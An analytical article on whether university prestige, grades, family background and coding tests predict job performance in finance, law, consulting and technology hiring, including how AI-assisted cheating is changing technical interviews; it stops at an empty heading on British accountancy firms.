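In a work sample test, candidates do a piece of the actual job. An unstructured interview lacks the fixed questions and scoring of a structured one. Grades would rank fairly low in the table. Academic performance has an average correlation of 0.21 with job performance across 114 samples, and 0.34 with performance in training across eight samples. It has almost no correlation with whether people leave the job. Grades predict performance better when the courses resemble the job, and professors' ratings of students predict it better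 than grades do.

University prestige is not among the 25 predictors that Sackett and colleagues compare, but we can roughly guess its validity. Suppose that, among a firm's applicants, a university's selectivity has a correlation of 0.6 (an invented figure) with its graduates' cognitive ability, and that selectivity predicts performance only because it reflects that ability. Its validity would then be 0.6 times that of an ability test. The revised estimate for ability tests is 0.31, so the validity of selectivity would be about 0.19, the same as that of an unstructured interview and less than half that of a structured one. The true figure could be higher if elite universities also select for diligence or teach useful skills, and it would be lower among applicants who all come from twenty selective universities.

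A firm that already gives good tests would gain even less from knowing a graduate's university. Sackett and colleagues calculated the validity of six selection methods used together. Removing the cognitive test reduced it only from 0.61 to 0.56, because the other methods already measured much of the same thing. A graduate's university is a less direct measure of ability than a cognitive test, so leaving it out should reduce validity by less.

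### The dispute over the revised figures

The revision depends on how researchers correct for range restriction. In some studies, they test applicants and later measure the performance of those who were hired. The firm has often used the test to choose them, so their scores vary much less than the applicants' scores and a large correction makes sense. But in about 80% of studies, researchers test existing employees, whom the firm hired by some other method. Sackett and colleagues argue that these employees' scores usually vary almost as much as applicants' would, and that earlier summaries inflated their results by applying the large correction to every study.

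Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, objected that range restriction can be substantial among existing employees too. Sackett and colleagues replied in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023) that this happens only in unusual circumstances, and that they favor a correction whenever researchers have the data to make one. Other critics still disagree. Ones, in *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, rejects the claim that cognitive tests are much less valid than psychologists had thought. Cucina and Hayes, in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, argue that the lower figure leads to several paradoxes. The argument continues in *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025), which several of the critics wrote together.

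Newer data suggest that cognitive tests predict job performance less well than earlier estimates implied. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) combined 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and found an average correlation of 0.16 before corrections and 0.22 after. The corrected figure depends on the correction used. Critics cite older data in which employees' scores varied about 70% as much as applicants' scores. If that were true of all these samples, the corrected correlation would be roughly 0.29, still well below the 0.51 that psychologists cited for two decades.

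Employers' reliance on degrees may be one reason for the decline. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability*, examined 649 validity figures from four periods and found that validity had fallen sharply while applicants for any given occupation had become more alike in ability. They attribute both changes to the spread of higher education and to employers who use a degree as a stand-in for an ability test, a practice they consider extremely inefficient. If they are right, ability tests have low validity among graduates because most people who would have scored badly had left the pool before anyone tested them, and ability may still matter to job performance.

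When researchers give employees a new test that played no part in hiring them, range restriction may well be small, as Sackett and colleagues say. But a firm with a school list has used the university's name to decide whom to consider. A weak correlation between university and performance among its staff may therefore need a large correction, which the firm can't make without knowing how widely its potential applicants' universities vary.

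The critics' objections mostly concern cognitive tests. Structured interviews and work samples predict job performance well in both the old and the revised estimates. But work sample and job knowledge tests suit candidates who have already learned the job, and banks and consultancies train their recruits after hiring them. Structured interviews can ask about general situations rather than job-specific ones, but Sackett and colleagues couldn't tell from existing research whether they work as well with inexperienced candidates. Cognitive tests have long been strong predictors of how well people learn in training, though nobody had yet rechecked those figures for the same overcorrection. So a firm that hires novices and trains them has fewer good alternatives to the university's name than a firm that hires people who can already do the work.

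## Performance evidence from finance, law and consulting firms

Japanese manufacturers and the US Navy differ greatly from the firms that rely most on school lists. Studies from finance and law cover more similar employers. For fund managers, researchers can measure output without relying on a boss's opinion, because a fund's returns are on record.

People often confuse three claims about these industries: that a person's university predicts how good their work will be, that it predicts who gets promoted, and that firms promote people from better-off families faster even though their work is no better. Any one of these could be true while the other two are false.

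### Fund managers and their colleges

In the best-known study, *Are Some Mutual Fund Managers Better Than Others?* (1999), Chevalier and Ellison examined managers of American growth and growth-and-income funds, which invest mainly in shares, from 1988 to 1994. They recorded each manager's age, whether the manager had an MBA, and the average SAT score at the manager's undergraduate college. They didn't have the managers' own SAT scores, so the average measures how selective the college was.

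Fund managers with different backgrounds had very different raw returns, but background itself did not explain most of the differences. MBA holders did better almost entirely because they took more market risk and bought more fashionable stocks. Younger managers did better partly because their funds charged less. The difference between colleges remained after adjusting for these factors. A Princeton graduate would be expected to beat a University of Florida graduate by 0.6 percentage points a year, according to *Are Some Mutual Fund Managers Better than Others?* (1997), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the working paper. Florida's average score was close to the middle of the sample, so this is roughly the difference between a top college and a typical one.

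On a $1 billion fund, 0.6 percentage points is $6 million a year, but the difference is small compared with luck. If chance alone typically moves a fund's return by 5 points in either direction each year, it would take nearly 280 years of results to show convincingly that one manager was 0.6 points better than average. A manager's college is therefore more useful to a company that hires hundreds of managers than to an investor judging one. Because an employer learns slowly from such noisy results, it also has reason to keep considering the college for longer.

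Two later studies found the same pattern. In *Investing in Talents*, Li, Zhang and Zhao (2011) studied a large sample of hedge fund managers, who run lightly regulated funds for institutions and wealthy people. Managers from colleges with higher SAT scores tended to earn higher returns, both before and after adjusting for risk, and to attract more new money. Investors may have been impressed by the managers' colleges, which would be rare evidence from clients themselves, but they may also have been chasing the higher returns.

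The other study, Chuprinin and Sosyura's *Family Descent as a Signal of Managerial Quality* (2018), covers 387 managers of 619 American share funds between 1975 and 2012. It measures performance by alpha, a fund's return minus the return expected for the risks it took. When a manager's college ranked ten percentiles higher on SAT scores, alpha was 0.21 points a year higher. The average manager's college was above the 82nd percentile, so the gap between there and the very top corresponds to a little under 0.4 points a year, somewhat less than Chevalier and Ellison's figure. The two studies aren't fully independent, because they overlap in time and both use data from the research company Morningstar.

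In fund management, the college a manager attended predicts performance. The relationship could be stronger among everyone who wanted the job, because these managers had already been selected.

The reason for this advantage is less clear. Chevalier and Ellison warned that managers from high-scoring colleges may work for companies with better support staff, lower hidden costs, or pay that makes people work harder. Part of the advantage would then come from the employer.

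Contacts are another possible explanation. Didisheim and Somoza (2022), in *Information Pools and Insider Trading*, found that the returns of managers from the same top university move together more closely than those of other alumni groups. They used an insider-trading scandal to link this to shared information. Chuprinin and Sosyura also cite research showing that managers did better with stocks of companies they were connected to through their education. Such contacts may help a fund profit, but they would be of little use in jobs that don't involve trading on information from former classmates.

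Evidence on higher degrees is mixed. *What a difference a PhD makes* (2013) matched investment products by type, size and past performance, and found that those run by people with PhDs returned about 0.43 percentage points more a year. But it counted a product as PhD-run if anyone in a key role at the firm had a PhD, so the comparison was partly between firms. Chuprinin and Sosyura found that a PhD had almost no effect, though only about 4% of the managers they studied, some fifteen people, had one.

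Hiring the people with the best individual prospects also may not produce the best team. In *Diverse Hedge Funds*, Lu, Naik and Teo (2023) found that teams with varied educational backgrounds, academic subjects, work experience, gender and race outperformed more uniform teams after adjustment for risk. To separate the effect of the team from the talent of its members, they also studied managers who ran one fund alone and another with colleagues. A company that hired everyone from the highest-scoring college might therefore lose some of the advantage it hoped to gain.

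### Managers from poor families, and the outcome test

Chuprinin and Sosyura focused mainly on the managers' parents. American law keeps individual census records closed for 72 years, so the latest census they could use was from 1940, and they limited the sample to managers born by 1945. They compared each father's income with the median in his state, using rent or home value when income was missing. Families in the poorest fifth of the sample were about 25% below the median, while those in the richest fifth had nearly seven times the median.

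Managers from the richest fifth trailed those from the poorest by up to 1.36 points a year, more than twice the gap between Princeton and Florida. They had attended more selective colleges, averaging the 89th percentile on SAT scores compared with the 74th for the poorest fifth, which should have given them an advantage of about 0.3 points. The performance gap widened when Chuprinin and Sosyura adjusted for education.

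They explain this with a model in which family money helps people get past the barriers to becoming a fund manager. A candidate gets the job if:

skill + b × family wealth > barrier

Here b is how much each unit of wealth helps a candidate. If rich and poor candidates start out equally skilled, the poor ones who get in will be better at the job, like hires from unlisted schools who had to score higher in interviews.

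With the outcome test, researchers work backwards from people's performance to look for unequal hiring standards, without having seen any hiring decisions. If one group had to clear a higher bar, its members who only just got in should outperform those who only just got in from the other group.

The weakness is that researchers usually can't tell who barely met the hiring bar, so they compare averages, which also depend on how many outstanding people each group contains. In the table, each applicant group's skills are spread evenly over the range shown, and the firm hires everyone above the bar.

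| Situation | Rich applicants' skill | Poor applicants' skill | Bar for rich | Bar for poor | Average rich hire | Average poor hire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher bar for the poor, equal skills | 40–100 | 40–100 | 60 | 80 | 80 | 90 |
| Same bar, poor applicants more skilled | 40–80 | 40–100 | 60 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Higher bar for the poor, rich applicants more skilled | 40–100 | 40–80 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 75 |

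Comparing averages gives the right answer in the first row. In the second, it suggests a bias against poor applicants that doesn't exist, and in the third it misses a real one.

Chuprinin and Sosyura argue that the fund industry was unlike the second row, because wealth buys education and connections that should make rich candidates better at the job. That is reasonable for the whole population, but less so for people who tried to become fund managers, because someone from a poor family who wasn't sure of their talent might never have paid to study far from home. The link between wealth and poor performance was indeed 45% stronger for every thousand kilometers between a manager's home and college. The higher bar for candidates from poor families may therefore have come partly from the cost of getting started, rather than from employers.

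Other results point more toward employers. The link was also about 39% stronger for each extra percentage point of unemployment in the year a manager entered the industry, since informal contacts matter more when jobs are scarce. In 2015, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, found that Bank of New York Mellon had lowered its standards for applicants from well-connected families, hiring interns who didn't meet the requirements of its regular program.

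Promotions are a better test than hiring because researchers can see all the candidates and how well each has performed. Chuprinin and Sosyura counted a manager as promoted when the assets they managed more than doubled within a month. Good returns generally raised the chance of promotion, but moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of family wealth removed more than 90% of this effect. Promotions for managers from rich families therefore depended much less on their results, though this doesn't mean that these managers won more promotions overall.

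Effort could also explain part of the performance gap. Managers from poorer families traded more often, and those from rich families became somewhat less active after their last parent died, when they had presumably inherited money. People who need the money may work harder, so they could outperform even if everyone had been held to the same standard. But the gap didn't narrow as managers from poor families earned money of their own, so effort is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

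The companies didn't seem to gain anything else by employing managers from rich families. These managers' funds attracted no more money from investors and charged no higher fees. This is evidence against the idea that clients pay for an upmarket image, at least in mutual funds, where most investors never meet the manager. It is weaker evidence about law firms, whose clients do meet their lawyers.

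Managers from less wealthy families were more common at firms where a few people ran most of the money, and tended to be less common at larger firms with a wider range of funds. The correlations are modest. One explanation is that firms choose more carefully when a single bad hire would hurt them.

These findings are about people who would now be over eighty. For younger managers, Chuprinin and Sosyura used college tuition as a rough measure of family wealth. Among managers whose colleges had similar SAT scores and admission rates, those whose colleges ranked 50 percentiles higher in tuition did slightly worse, by 0.28 points a year. The difference was about as large among managers born since 1960, but that group was too small to rule out no difference. Tuition is also only loosely related to a father's income (a correlation of 0.36), partly because expensive colleges give scholarships.

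The outcome test also applies to colleges. If fund companies had favored graduates of selective colleges by more than their ability justified, the graduates of other colleges who were hired anyway should have outperformed them, but they did worse. Averages could mislead here too, but the simplest reading is that the industry overvalued a rich family but not a selective college. "Pedigree" covers both, so someone who looked only at how the privileged managers performed could miss that the college was informative and the family's wealth wasn't.

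The same reasoning appears in research on race. Institutional Investor's *These Hedge Fund Managers Have Been Outperforming for Decades* describes a paper that found that funds run by racial minorities had alphas 4% higher than other funds. But minority managers raised an average of $59 million for their first product, a third less than white managers. Here investors set the standard that managers must meet, and the paper again compares averages.

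### Class, performance and promotion in British firms

Few jobs outside investing have a measure of performance as independent as a fund's returns. The main British evidence comes from the Bridge Group, a social equality consultancy, and relies on employers' own ratings of their staff.

Its study of early-career lawyers used data on nearly 3,000 people, according to the Law Gazette. Participating firms included Allen & Overy, Clifford Chance and Linklaters, three of London's most prestigious. Trainees from state schools were 75% more likely than those from fee-paying schools to be in the top tenth of performers.

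That difference is smaller than it sounds. If 40% of the trainees had gone to fee-paying schools, about 7% of that group would be in the top tenth, compared with 12% of the state-school trainees. If performance in both groups follows a bell curve with the same spread, the averages would differ by about 0.3 standard deviations, and a randomly chosen state-school trainee would outperform a randomly chosen fee-paying-school trainee about 59% of the time.

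Supervisors' ratings can be biased, but the obvious bias here would be against state-school trainees. Ashley and Empson found that London law firms valued an upmarket accent and manner, so if partners let this affect their ratings, they would have scored state-school trainees lower than they deserved. The result is what one would expect if firms had held state-school applicants to a higher standard, though the outcome test's weakness applies here too.

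At these firms, lawyers from lower socio-economic backgrounds had better performance ratings but slower promotion. They were less likely to progress and more likely to leave, according to Hogan Lovells' *Bridge Group Research*, a summary by one of the participating firms. A second Bridge Group study found that they took about a year and a half longer to become partners. Their higher rate of leaving differs from what Shukla found in India, where graduates from disadvantaged castes stayed longer in their first jobs.

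One explanation in the Law Gazette's report, based on conversations with current and former employees, is that these lawyers put too much effort into fitting in, for example by toning down their accents. Another possibility is that the firms promoted people who seemed more like partners.

These figures are about the secondary schools lawyers attended. A state-school trainee may well have a Cambridge degree, so a firm can't use the results to decide whether to prefer Cambridge graduates. The results also don't test the American firms' ranking of law schools. To test that, a firm would need to compare the quality of later work, or the chance of making partner, among lawyers from different law schools, taking account of their grades.

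The Bridge Group then tried to repeat the analysis in finance. *Who gets ahead and how?* surveyed 7,780 people in 2020 at eight organizations, including three regulators (one of them the Bank of England), the asset manager BlackRock and the bank Santander. It classed people by the job their household's main earner had when they were 14. Those whose parents had jobs such as cleaner or driver waited about 19 months on average for a promotion or a substantial pay rise, compared with about 15 months for the children of professionals and senior managers. The Bridge Group puts the difference at 25%, rising to 32% for Black employees from lower socioeconomic backgrounds.

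The Bridge Group's study found no statistical link between background and performance, and concluded that performance couldn't explain the slower progress. That conclusion is too strong. Employers had rated 82% of staff in the same middle category, so, as the Bridge Group acknowledges, the data would be unlikely to show a difference even if one existed. The study could also only partly match types of work across the organizations. Some of the gap may therefore come from which departments people work in, since some promote faster than others.

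One of the report's most striking findings, that 89% of senior staff came from higher backgrounds compared with 47% of junior staff, also needs care. Given the size of each tier and the overall average of 51%, the share in the middle tier must have been about 46%, so nearly all the increase would have to happen between the middle and senior tiers. The share who went to fee-paying schools rises more evenly, from about 11% of junior staff to 19% of middle-ranking staff and 25% of senior staff. But a snapshot can't separate slower promotion from changes in hiring, because most senior staff joined earlier.

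The Bridge Group also interviewed 102 staff about how people got ahead. Many said getting ahead required a senior sponsor, who secured the best assignments for a junior colleague and made sure others noticed. Sponsors tended to choose people like themselves, and one interviewee described bonding with a manager over cricket and golf. If this is common, even an honest performance rating can reflect background, because people with sponsors get better assignments.

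Bridge Group's *New Progress Together research data published* (2025), produced with the membership body Progress Together, covers a much larger group, more than 210,000 employees at 40 British financial firms. Employees from lower socioeconomic backgrounds took 16% longer to reach senior roles, a delay of nearly two years. This isn't necessarily an improvement on the earlier study's 25%, because that study measured the time to any promotion at a different set of employers. The Bridge Group calls socioeconomic background the strongest single predictor of who reaches senior leadership. The full report is titled *Performance, not privilege*, but the published findings include no measure of how well people did their jobs.

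There is good evidence that class predicts promotion in British finance, but very weak evidence on whether it predicts output. As in law, the data cover family and secondary school, so they don't show whether a university's name predicts promotion or output.

### Consulting

Consultancies have published very little about how their recruits perform. The Bridge Group compared who gets into different professions and found that about 59% of British management consultants come from higher socio-economic backgrounds, versus 53% of solicitors and 33% of the whole workforce. The closest evidence on performance is Taras and colleagues' study of students on consulting projects, in which a university's rank made only a small difference.

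The results for fund managers are a poor substitute for evidence on consultants. A fund manager makes decisions alone and sees the results in numbers, while consultants work in teams and give advice that the client may ignore. Managing a fund also requires none of the persuasion that consultancies say they look for when they assess polish.

A large consultancy could study the question with its own staff reviews, but would have trouble finding enough people from unlisted schools to compare. Suppose graduates of listed schools perform 0.2 standard deviations better than other hires. The firm would need reviews of about 200 people from unlisted schools to have an 80% chance of detecting this, even if it had thousands from listed ones. At ten such hires a year, that would take twenty years. A difference of 0.5 standard deviations would take only about 32 people, or a little over three years.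 The firm could therefore discover fairly soon that graduates of listed schools were much better consultants, but not that they were only slightly better or no better.

Even then, the people being compared may have faced different standards. A consultancy could avoid this by giving applicants from both groups the same test, hiring those above a single cut-off, and comparing the people who had only just passed. This would be an outcome test on marginal hires. Chuprinin and Sosyura couldn't run one because they had no record of how close each manager had come to being rejected.

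## School lists and coding tests in large technology companies

Technology companies rely on tests more than consultancies do. An applicant for an engineering job usually has to write code while an interviewer watches, and the name of the applicant's university doesn't affect whether the code works. But a company tests only the people it decides to interview, and Google, the best-documented case, for years used a ranking of schools to decide where to recruit.

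### Campus tiers, internships and referrals

Google put Stanford and MIT in an "elite" category and sorted other universities, including big producers of engineers such as Georgia Tech, into "tier 1" and "tier 2". Tiku (2021) reported this in *This might be why there are few Black engineers in Big Tech*, using internal documents and interviews with current and former staff. Google left historically Black colleges out of the tiers and called them "long tail" schools, because they might take a long time to produce many graduates qualified to work there. Recruiters used the ranking to set budgets and hiring priorities, and other companies copied Google's approach. Google agreed to drop the ranking in the summer of 2020, after about a dozen of its college recruiters, all of them Black, argued that it perpetuated racial bias.

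The tiers resemble the core and target lists of banks and consultancies, and technology companies compete with those firms for the same students. Rivera told Ethier (2016), in *Elite MBA Hiring Unequal, But Changing*, that technology companies pushed into campus recruiting after the 2008 financial crisis, when they could present themselves as a contrast to unpopular banks. Google says in *Supporting HBCU students on the path to tech careers* that it expanded its recruiting to more than 900 schools in a decade. The average finance or consulting firm visits about twenty. A company that recruits at 900 schools could still spend most of its recruiting budget at ten of them.

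Many engineers start as interns, and those who do well get an offer to return. The company can watch an intern work for weeks before making that offer, which gives it better evidence than an interview would, but only about students it has already picked.

Google also differs from banks in who makes the hiring decision. Laszlo Bock, who ran its human resources department, said in Kleiner Perkins' *How Google Thinks About Hiring, Management and Culture* that interviewers tend to make a snap judgment and then look for evidence to confirm it. Google therefore gave the decision to a committee whose only job was to keep quality high. This gave Google managers less opportunity than bankers have to argue for a candidate who shared an interest of theirs, such as running.

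Most engineers don't have to reassure clients, so a company has little reason to select them for polish, but candidates were still judged on cultural fit. Recruiters told Tiku that they sometimes had to ask hiring committees to reconsider feedback that a student from a historically Black college was not a "culture fit". Google says it stopped hiring for culture fit in 2017 and now looks for "culture add", meaning what a person would bring that the company lacks.

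Someone from an unlisted school can also get in through a referral. In *interviewing.io* (Azoulay, Reavis and King, 2023), Aline Lerner, who founded the interview-practice company of that name, says that applicants who don't look good on paper have very little chance of an interview at a well-known company unless they know someone there. Students at a university that sends dozens of graduates to Google each year are more likely to know someone, so referrals can have the same effect as a school list even if the company doesn't have one.

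### What Google reported about its own hires

Bock became the best-known critic of hiring on grades after a New York Times interview, Bryant's *In Head-Hunting, Big Data May Not Be Such a Big Deal* (2013). In it, he described four findings from Google's analyses of its own staff.

| What Google examined | What Bock said it found |
|---|---|
| Interviewers' scores | "Zero relationship" with later performance across tens of thousands of interviews, apart from one interviewer |
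| Grades and test scores | No correlation with performance, except a slight one for brand-new graduates |
| Brainteasers, such as how many golf balls fit in an airplane | They "don't predict anything" |
| Structured behavioral interviews, with a consistent scoring guide | They "work well" |

Google never published the analyses. Bock gave no correlations, did not explain how Google measured performance, and did not mention any correction for range restriction. He discussed grades but not universities, so the interview doesn't show whether a graduate's school matters at Google, though people often cite it as evidence that it doesn't.

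Google stopped asking experienced applicants for transcripts but still asked people who were only a few years out of school, including the new graduates whom companies recruit on campus. Bock's explanation was that college requires different skills from work and that people change. He softened his tone the next year, telling the columnist Thomas Friedman in the Dayton Daily News' *How to get a job at Google* that good grades "certainly don't hurt".

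Chabris and Wai (2014) replied in *Hire like Google?* that Bock's figures covered only people Google had already hired. Because Google had long screened on grades, range restriction could have made grades look worthless even if they had been useful for choosing among applicants.

The finding about interviewers has the same problem, since nobody knows how the rejected candidates would have performed. Google also assessed whether any individual interviewer was good at hiring. One person's score is noisy, so the average of several could predict performance even if no single score does. Bock said the one successful interviewer was the world's leading expert in a narrow specialty and interviewed only for that. This is a good explanation, but in a company with thousands of interviewers, a few will look excellent by luck.

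Bock repeated the points about brainteasers and structured questions after publishing his book *Work Rules!* in 2015. Both points are believable, and wider research on hiring also favors structured interviews. But his statements add little to that research, because he never said how large the advantage was at Google or what Google compared structured interviews with.

According to Quartz's *Why Google doesn’t care about hiring top college graduates*, Google had also moved away from brand-name schools by 2014, and Bock thought that graduates of top schools could lack "intellectual humility". Yet Google's recruiters were still ranking campuses six years later. Both can be true because a hiring committee might ignore the name Stanford on a candidate's file, while the recruiting budget made Stanford students much more likely to become candidates.

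### Interviews where nobody knows the school

The most direct evidence on schools and coding ability comes from interviewing.io, where engineers practice technical interviews anonymously. They share a code editor and a voice line with an interviewer, usually from a company like Google or Facebook, who rates their technical skill from 1 to 4. A 3 generally means the engineer would have advanced. The interviewer doesn't see which university the engineer attended, so its name can't influence the score.

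Jordan, in *We looked at how a thousand college students performed in technical interviews*, compared about 1,000 juniors and seniors from four tiers of school, ranging from MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley to schools outside the top 50. Interview performance did not differ significantly, in the statistical sense, between the tiers.

This is weaker evidence for equality than it seems. If the students were evenly divided among the tiers, the true difference between two tiers would have to be about a quarter of a standard deviation for a comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With juniors and seniors tested separately, it would have to be about 0.35 standard deviations. The bottom tier also included Vanderbilt and the University of California at Santa Barbara, which are fairly well known.

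Every student had also passed a 15-minute coding test before the interview, and Jordan doesn't report how many from each tier failed it. If 80% of the students at elite schools passed and only 20% of the others did, those who passed might well be equally good, but an employer would still find four times as many of them per hundred applicants at the elite schools. The result therefore supports a narrower but still useful claim that the university's name may add little information once applicants have passed a short test of the right skill.

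Jordan acknowledges that the students chose to practice, so the best ones at top schools may have stayed away. Jordan replies that about a quarter of the 7,000 people who signed up on the site's first day were senior engineers from companies like Google and Facebook. This shows that strong engineers also want practice, but it doesn't show that strong students from every tier were equally likely to join.

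An earlier analysis by the same company found that school did matter. In *Lessons from 3,000 technical interviews*, Lerner compared engineers who averaged about five years' experience. Only three of the attributes examined had a statistically significant relation to their scores: a top computer science school, a well-known previous employer, and online courses from Udacity or Coursera. School had the smallest effect of the three. Having a master's degree or having founded a company made no significant difference.

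interviewing.io had a commercial interest in these results. It offered employers access to people who had done well in practice, so it stood to gain if they stopped relying on résumés. Azoulay and colleagues describe two important deals falling through within weeks of each other in early 2020, one of them with Snap. Lerner's finding deserves somewhat more trust than Jordan's on this account, because Lerner had argued loudly against pedigree and published a result that went the other way. Neither analysis followed anyone into a job, so both concern performance in interviews only.

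### Practice and familiarity

Hiding the university's name removes any advantage from its prestige, but candidates still benefit from what they learned there about interviews. Lerner thinks students from top schools did better partly because those schools have rigorous algorithms courses and a culture of preparing for technical phone interviews. April Christina Curley, who led Google's recruiting at historically Black colleges for six years, told Tiku that Stanford had offered formal classes on preparing for technical interviews.

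Lerner's data on online courses fit this explanation. Engineers from other schools who had taken one scored higher than graduates of top schools. Among graduates of top schools, taking a course made no apparent difference, perhaps because they already knew the material. Lerner warns, though, that people who take such courses tend to be unusually driven, and many of the popular courses taught algorithms, which would improve programming as well as interviewing.

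Google saw a gap in skills as well as familiarity. According to an internal proposal from 2013, computer science students at historically Black colleges struggled with "the most basic of coding, algorithms and data structures". The proposal was to send a Google engineer to teach the introductory course at Howard University, with more project work and Python in place of C++. Ten of the 60 students in the pilot got internships. We can't tell whether they had become better programmers, learned what Google's interviewers wanted, or just come to Google's attention.

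Curley also ran sessions on technical questions and practical matters, such as how to arrange a meeting with a manager. Curley said that Google began to see this as an unfair advantage around 2016 and told her to stop in 2020. Google fired her that September and disputes her account of the dismissal. If Stanford students get similar help from their university, ending the sessions restored a difference in the help students get at different campuses.

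A coding test is a fairer screen than a school's name, but it isn't neutral. A low score is accurate when students lack a skill the job requires, but the company loses people it wanted when students have the skill and score low because they have never had to talk through a problem at a whiteboard. To tell these cases apart, an employer could give every applicant the same practice materials, then check whether the score gap between campuses narrowed and whether scores still predicted later job performance. Sending out sample questions costs almost nothing, and without them, applicants who can afford practice will buy it. *State of the software engineering job market in 2026, part 2* (Gergely Orosz, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI account for 51% of requests for interviewing.io's paid coaching.

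### Fewer jobs for new graduates

New graduates made up about one in ten engineering hires at larger American technology companies in 2025, down from nearly three in ten in 2023, according to Orosz. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2026) estimates that entry-level hiring has fallen since 2019 by about 65% at twelve large technology companies and about 76% at early-stage startups. Unemployment among recent computer science graduates is 6.1%, according to New York Fed figures cited in *The CS Degree Isn’t Dead. The Entry-Level Pipeline Is* (Jenney, 2026).

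Orosz found that a growing share of the new graduates who get hired come from the top 20 computer science schools. Even so, SignalFire reports that 2025 graduates of the top 20 engineering programs were 45% less likely to join one of the twelve companies as engineers than graduates a few years earlier, and twice as likely as the class of 2022 to call themselves founders. Slashdot's *Stanford Computer Science Grads Find Their Degrees No Longer Guarantee Jobs* summarizes a Los Angeles Times report in which a Stanford professor described the university's graduates as struggling.

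These trends are compatible. Suppose a company used to hire 100 graduates a year, 30 of them from top schools. If it now hires 65% fewer in total but only 45% fewer from top schools, it hires 35 people, of whom about 16 are from top schools. Their share has risen from 30% to 47%, while far fewer of them have jobs. (SignalFire's two percentages cover different years and jobs, so this is only an illustration.)

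A recruiter quoted in Business Insider's *So much for the death of the elite degree* says that the most sought-after technology companies use academic background to weed out thousands of applicants. Smaller hiring targets would also favor graduates of a company's listed schools, even if nobody's opinion of universities had changed, because a company that needs fewer graduates has less reason to look elsewhere. Burleigh (2026) reports in *Tech used to be a mecca for young talent* that AI startups also favor workers with top degrees, though older ones.

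Open applications have also become less useful. For *Tech jobs market in 2026, part 3*, Orosz (2026) heard from more than 50 hiring managers and job seekers and found that employers have given up on open applications because AI-written and sometimes bogus ones fill their inboxes. That makes personal contacts more valuable, and applicants from unlisted schools tend to have fewer of them.

### AI help and the return to the interview room

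A remote coding test used to be a cheap way to examine people from anywhere, but AI has made it much less informative. In the earlier example, 60% of strong applicants and 5% of weak ones pass a cheap test honestly. If a fifth of each group now passes by having an AI model write the answers, the pass rates become 68% and 24%, so strong applicants pass less than three times as often as weak ones. If 1% of applicants are strong, the share of strong applicants among those who pass falls from 10.8% to 2.8%.

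Some companies have responded by meeting candidates in person. Google now requires at least one in-person round, and McKinsey asks its hiring managers to schedule one, according to *Major Companies Including Google and McKinsey Are Bringing Back In-Person Job Interviews* (Shibu, 2025). Axios' *Companies embrace in-person interviews to dodge the chatbots* (2025) reports that Cisco has also brought back in-person interviews. In heise online's *Cheating with AI*, the head of one technology recruiting company estimated that a third of its clients now ask for them, up from about 5% a year earlier.

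In-person rounds make coding tests accurate again but cost more, especially when candidates live far away. The added cost is small for a company that flies in only its finalists, but a company that no longer trusts remote tests at any stage has a new reason to prefer campuses it already visits, where it can watch twenty students write code in a day.

Other companies let candidates use AI and test whether they understand the result. *Tips for Using AI Tools in Technical Interviews* (Jenney, 2026) describes such interviews from the perspective of Brian Jenney, a software engineer. One candidate's solution worked, but he couldn't explain its first line, and about 20% of the candidates similarly couldn't say how their solutions worked. This suggests that asking applicants about their take-home tests for five minutes could show whether they understand what they submitted.

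Google is trying a more elaborate version, a "code comprehension" round in which candidates read, debug and improve existing code with Gemini, Google's AI model, while interviewers judge how well they prompt it and check its output. Northeastern University's *Google’s AI-Assisted Coding Interview (2026 Guide)* (2026) adds that AI generated 75% of Google's new code by April 2026, so this round is closer to the job than writing an algorithm from memory. The pilot covers early and mid-career roles on selected American teams, according to Entrepreneur's *Google Is Testing a New Rule That Could Transform Job Interviews*.

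Employers haven't settled on whether to allow AI in interviews. In a 2026 survey by CoderPad, which sells interview software, 34% of hiring leaders said they did not allow it in interviews and assessments. Demir (2026) cites this figure in *Coding Interviews Should Evaluate AI Collaboration* and argues that employers should allow AI. Interviews that allow AI could also open another gap between campuses, since some students will have had more practice with the best models than others.

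Felix Rieseberg, an engineering manager at Anthropic, has gone further and stopped giving coding interviews because the company's model Claude is better at them than most applicants, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (2026). He told junior engineers that "hunger beats tenure" (Cawley, 2026, *Anthropic hiring manager says he stopped giving coding interviews*). But hunger is harder to score than a program, and an interviewer who looks for it without agreed questions may reward the same excitement that won over the bankers in Rivera's study.

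### Quantitative trading firms

Trading firms that invest their own money have few clients to impress, and they can set problems with right answers. At Jane Street, one of the best known, candidates work through a programming problem with one or two interviewers and talk as they work. The firm judges how they communicate by how they explain the problem, and an interviewer learns more about a future colleague from that than from small talk about hobbies such as rowing.

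Jane Street wrote in *Our software engineering interviews are changing (a little)*, published in November 2026, that most of its rounds will remain traditional coding interviews without AI. Since the summer it has been trying new rounds in its on-site interviews for campus candidates. In these rounds, candidates write less code and do more software design, check more code for correctness, and make more use of AI to produce it. Candidates don't need an elaborate method for working with AI, because Jane Street thinks it can recognize good instincts for building software without one.

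There is little evidence on how much such firms value competition results, beyond the anonymous hedge fund trader's comment on Caplan's post. A competition result would at least be a better signal than a varsity sport, since solving hard problems quickly is closer to the work.

These firms still hire heavily from well-known universities. The finance careers site eFinancialCareers has ranked the 25 universities Jane Street likes best, and the recruiter quoted by Business Insider saw top schools regaining importance, particularly in quantitative finance. However, eFinancialCareers also suggested that an applicant's school may not matter much. It found that two thirds of Jane Street's 2025 interns had studied computer science and a third mathematics, with many studying both. Jane Street's staff say that courses and projects are the most important part of a degree.

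The University of Waterloo in Canada appears on that list beside MIT and Cambridge. The university attributes its place to a program that requires several internships before graduation (University of Waterloo, 2026). If that is right, Jane Street values Waterloo partly for its students' work experience, which employers could also look for in applicants from anywhere else.

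## What happened when employers widened their lists

Several large employers loosened their academic screens between 2015 and 2023, including Google, which dropped its campus tiers in 2020. They mostly announced how many more people had applied or how many more universities they had reached. Both numbers can grow without any change in who gets hired. Showing whether the screens had been keeping able people out would require data on whether employers hired different people and how well those people worked.

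### EY and other British accountancy firms

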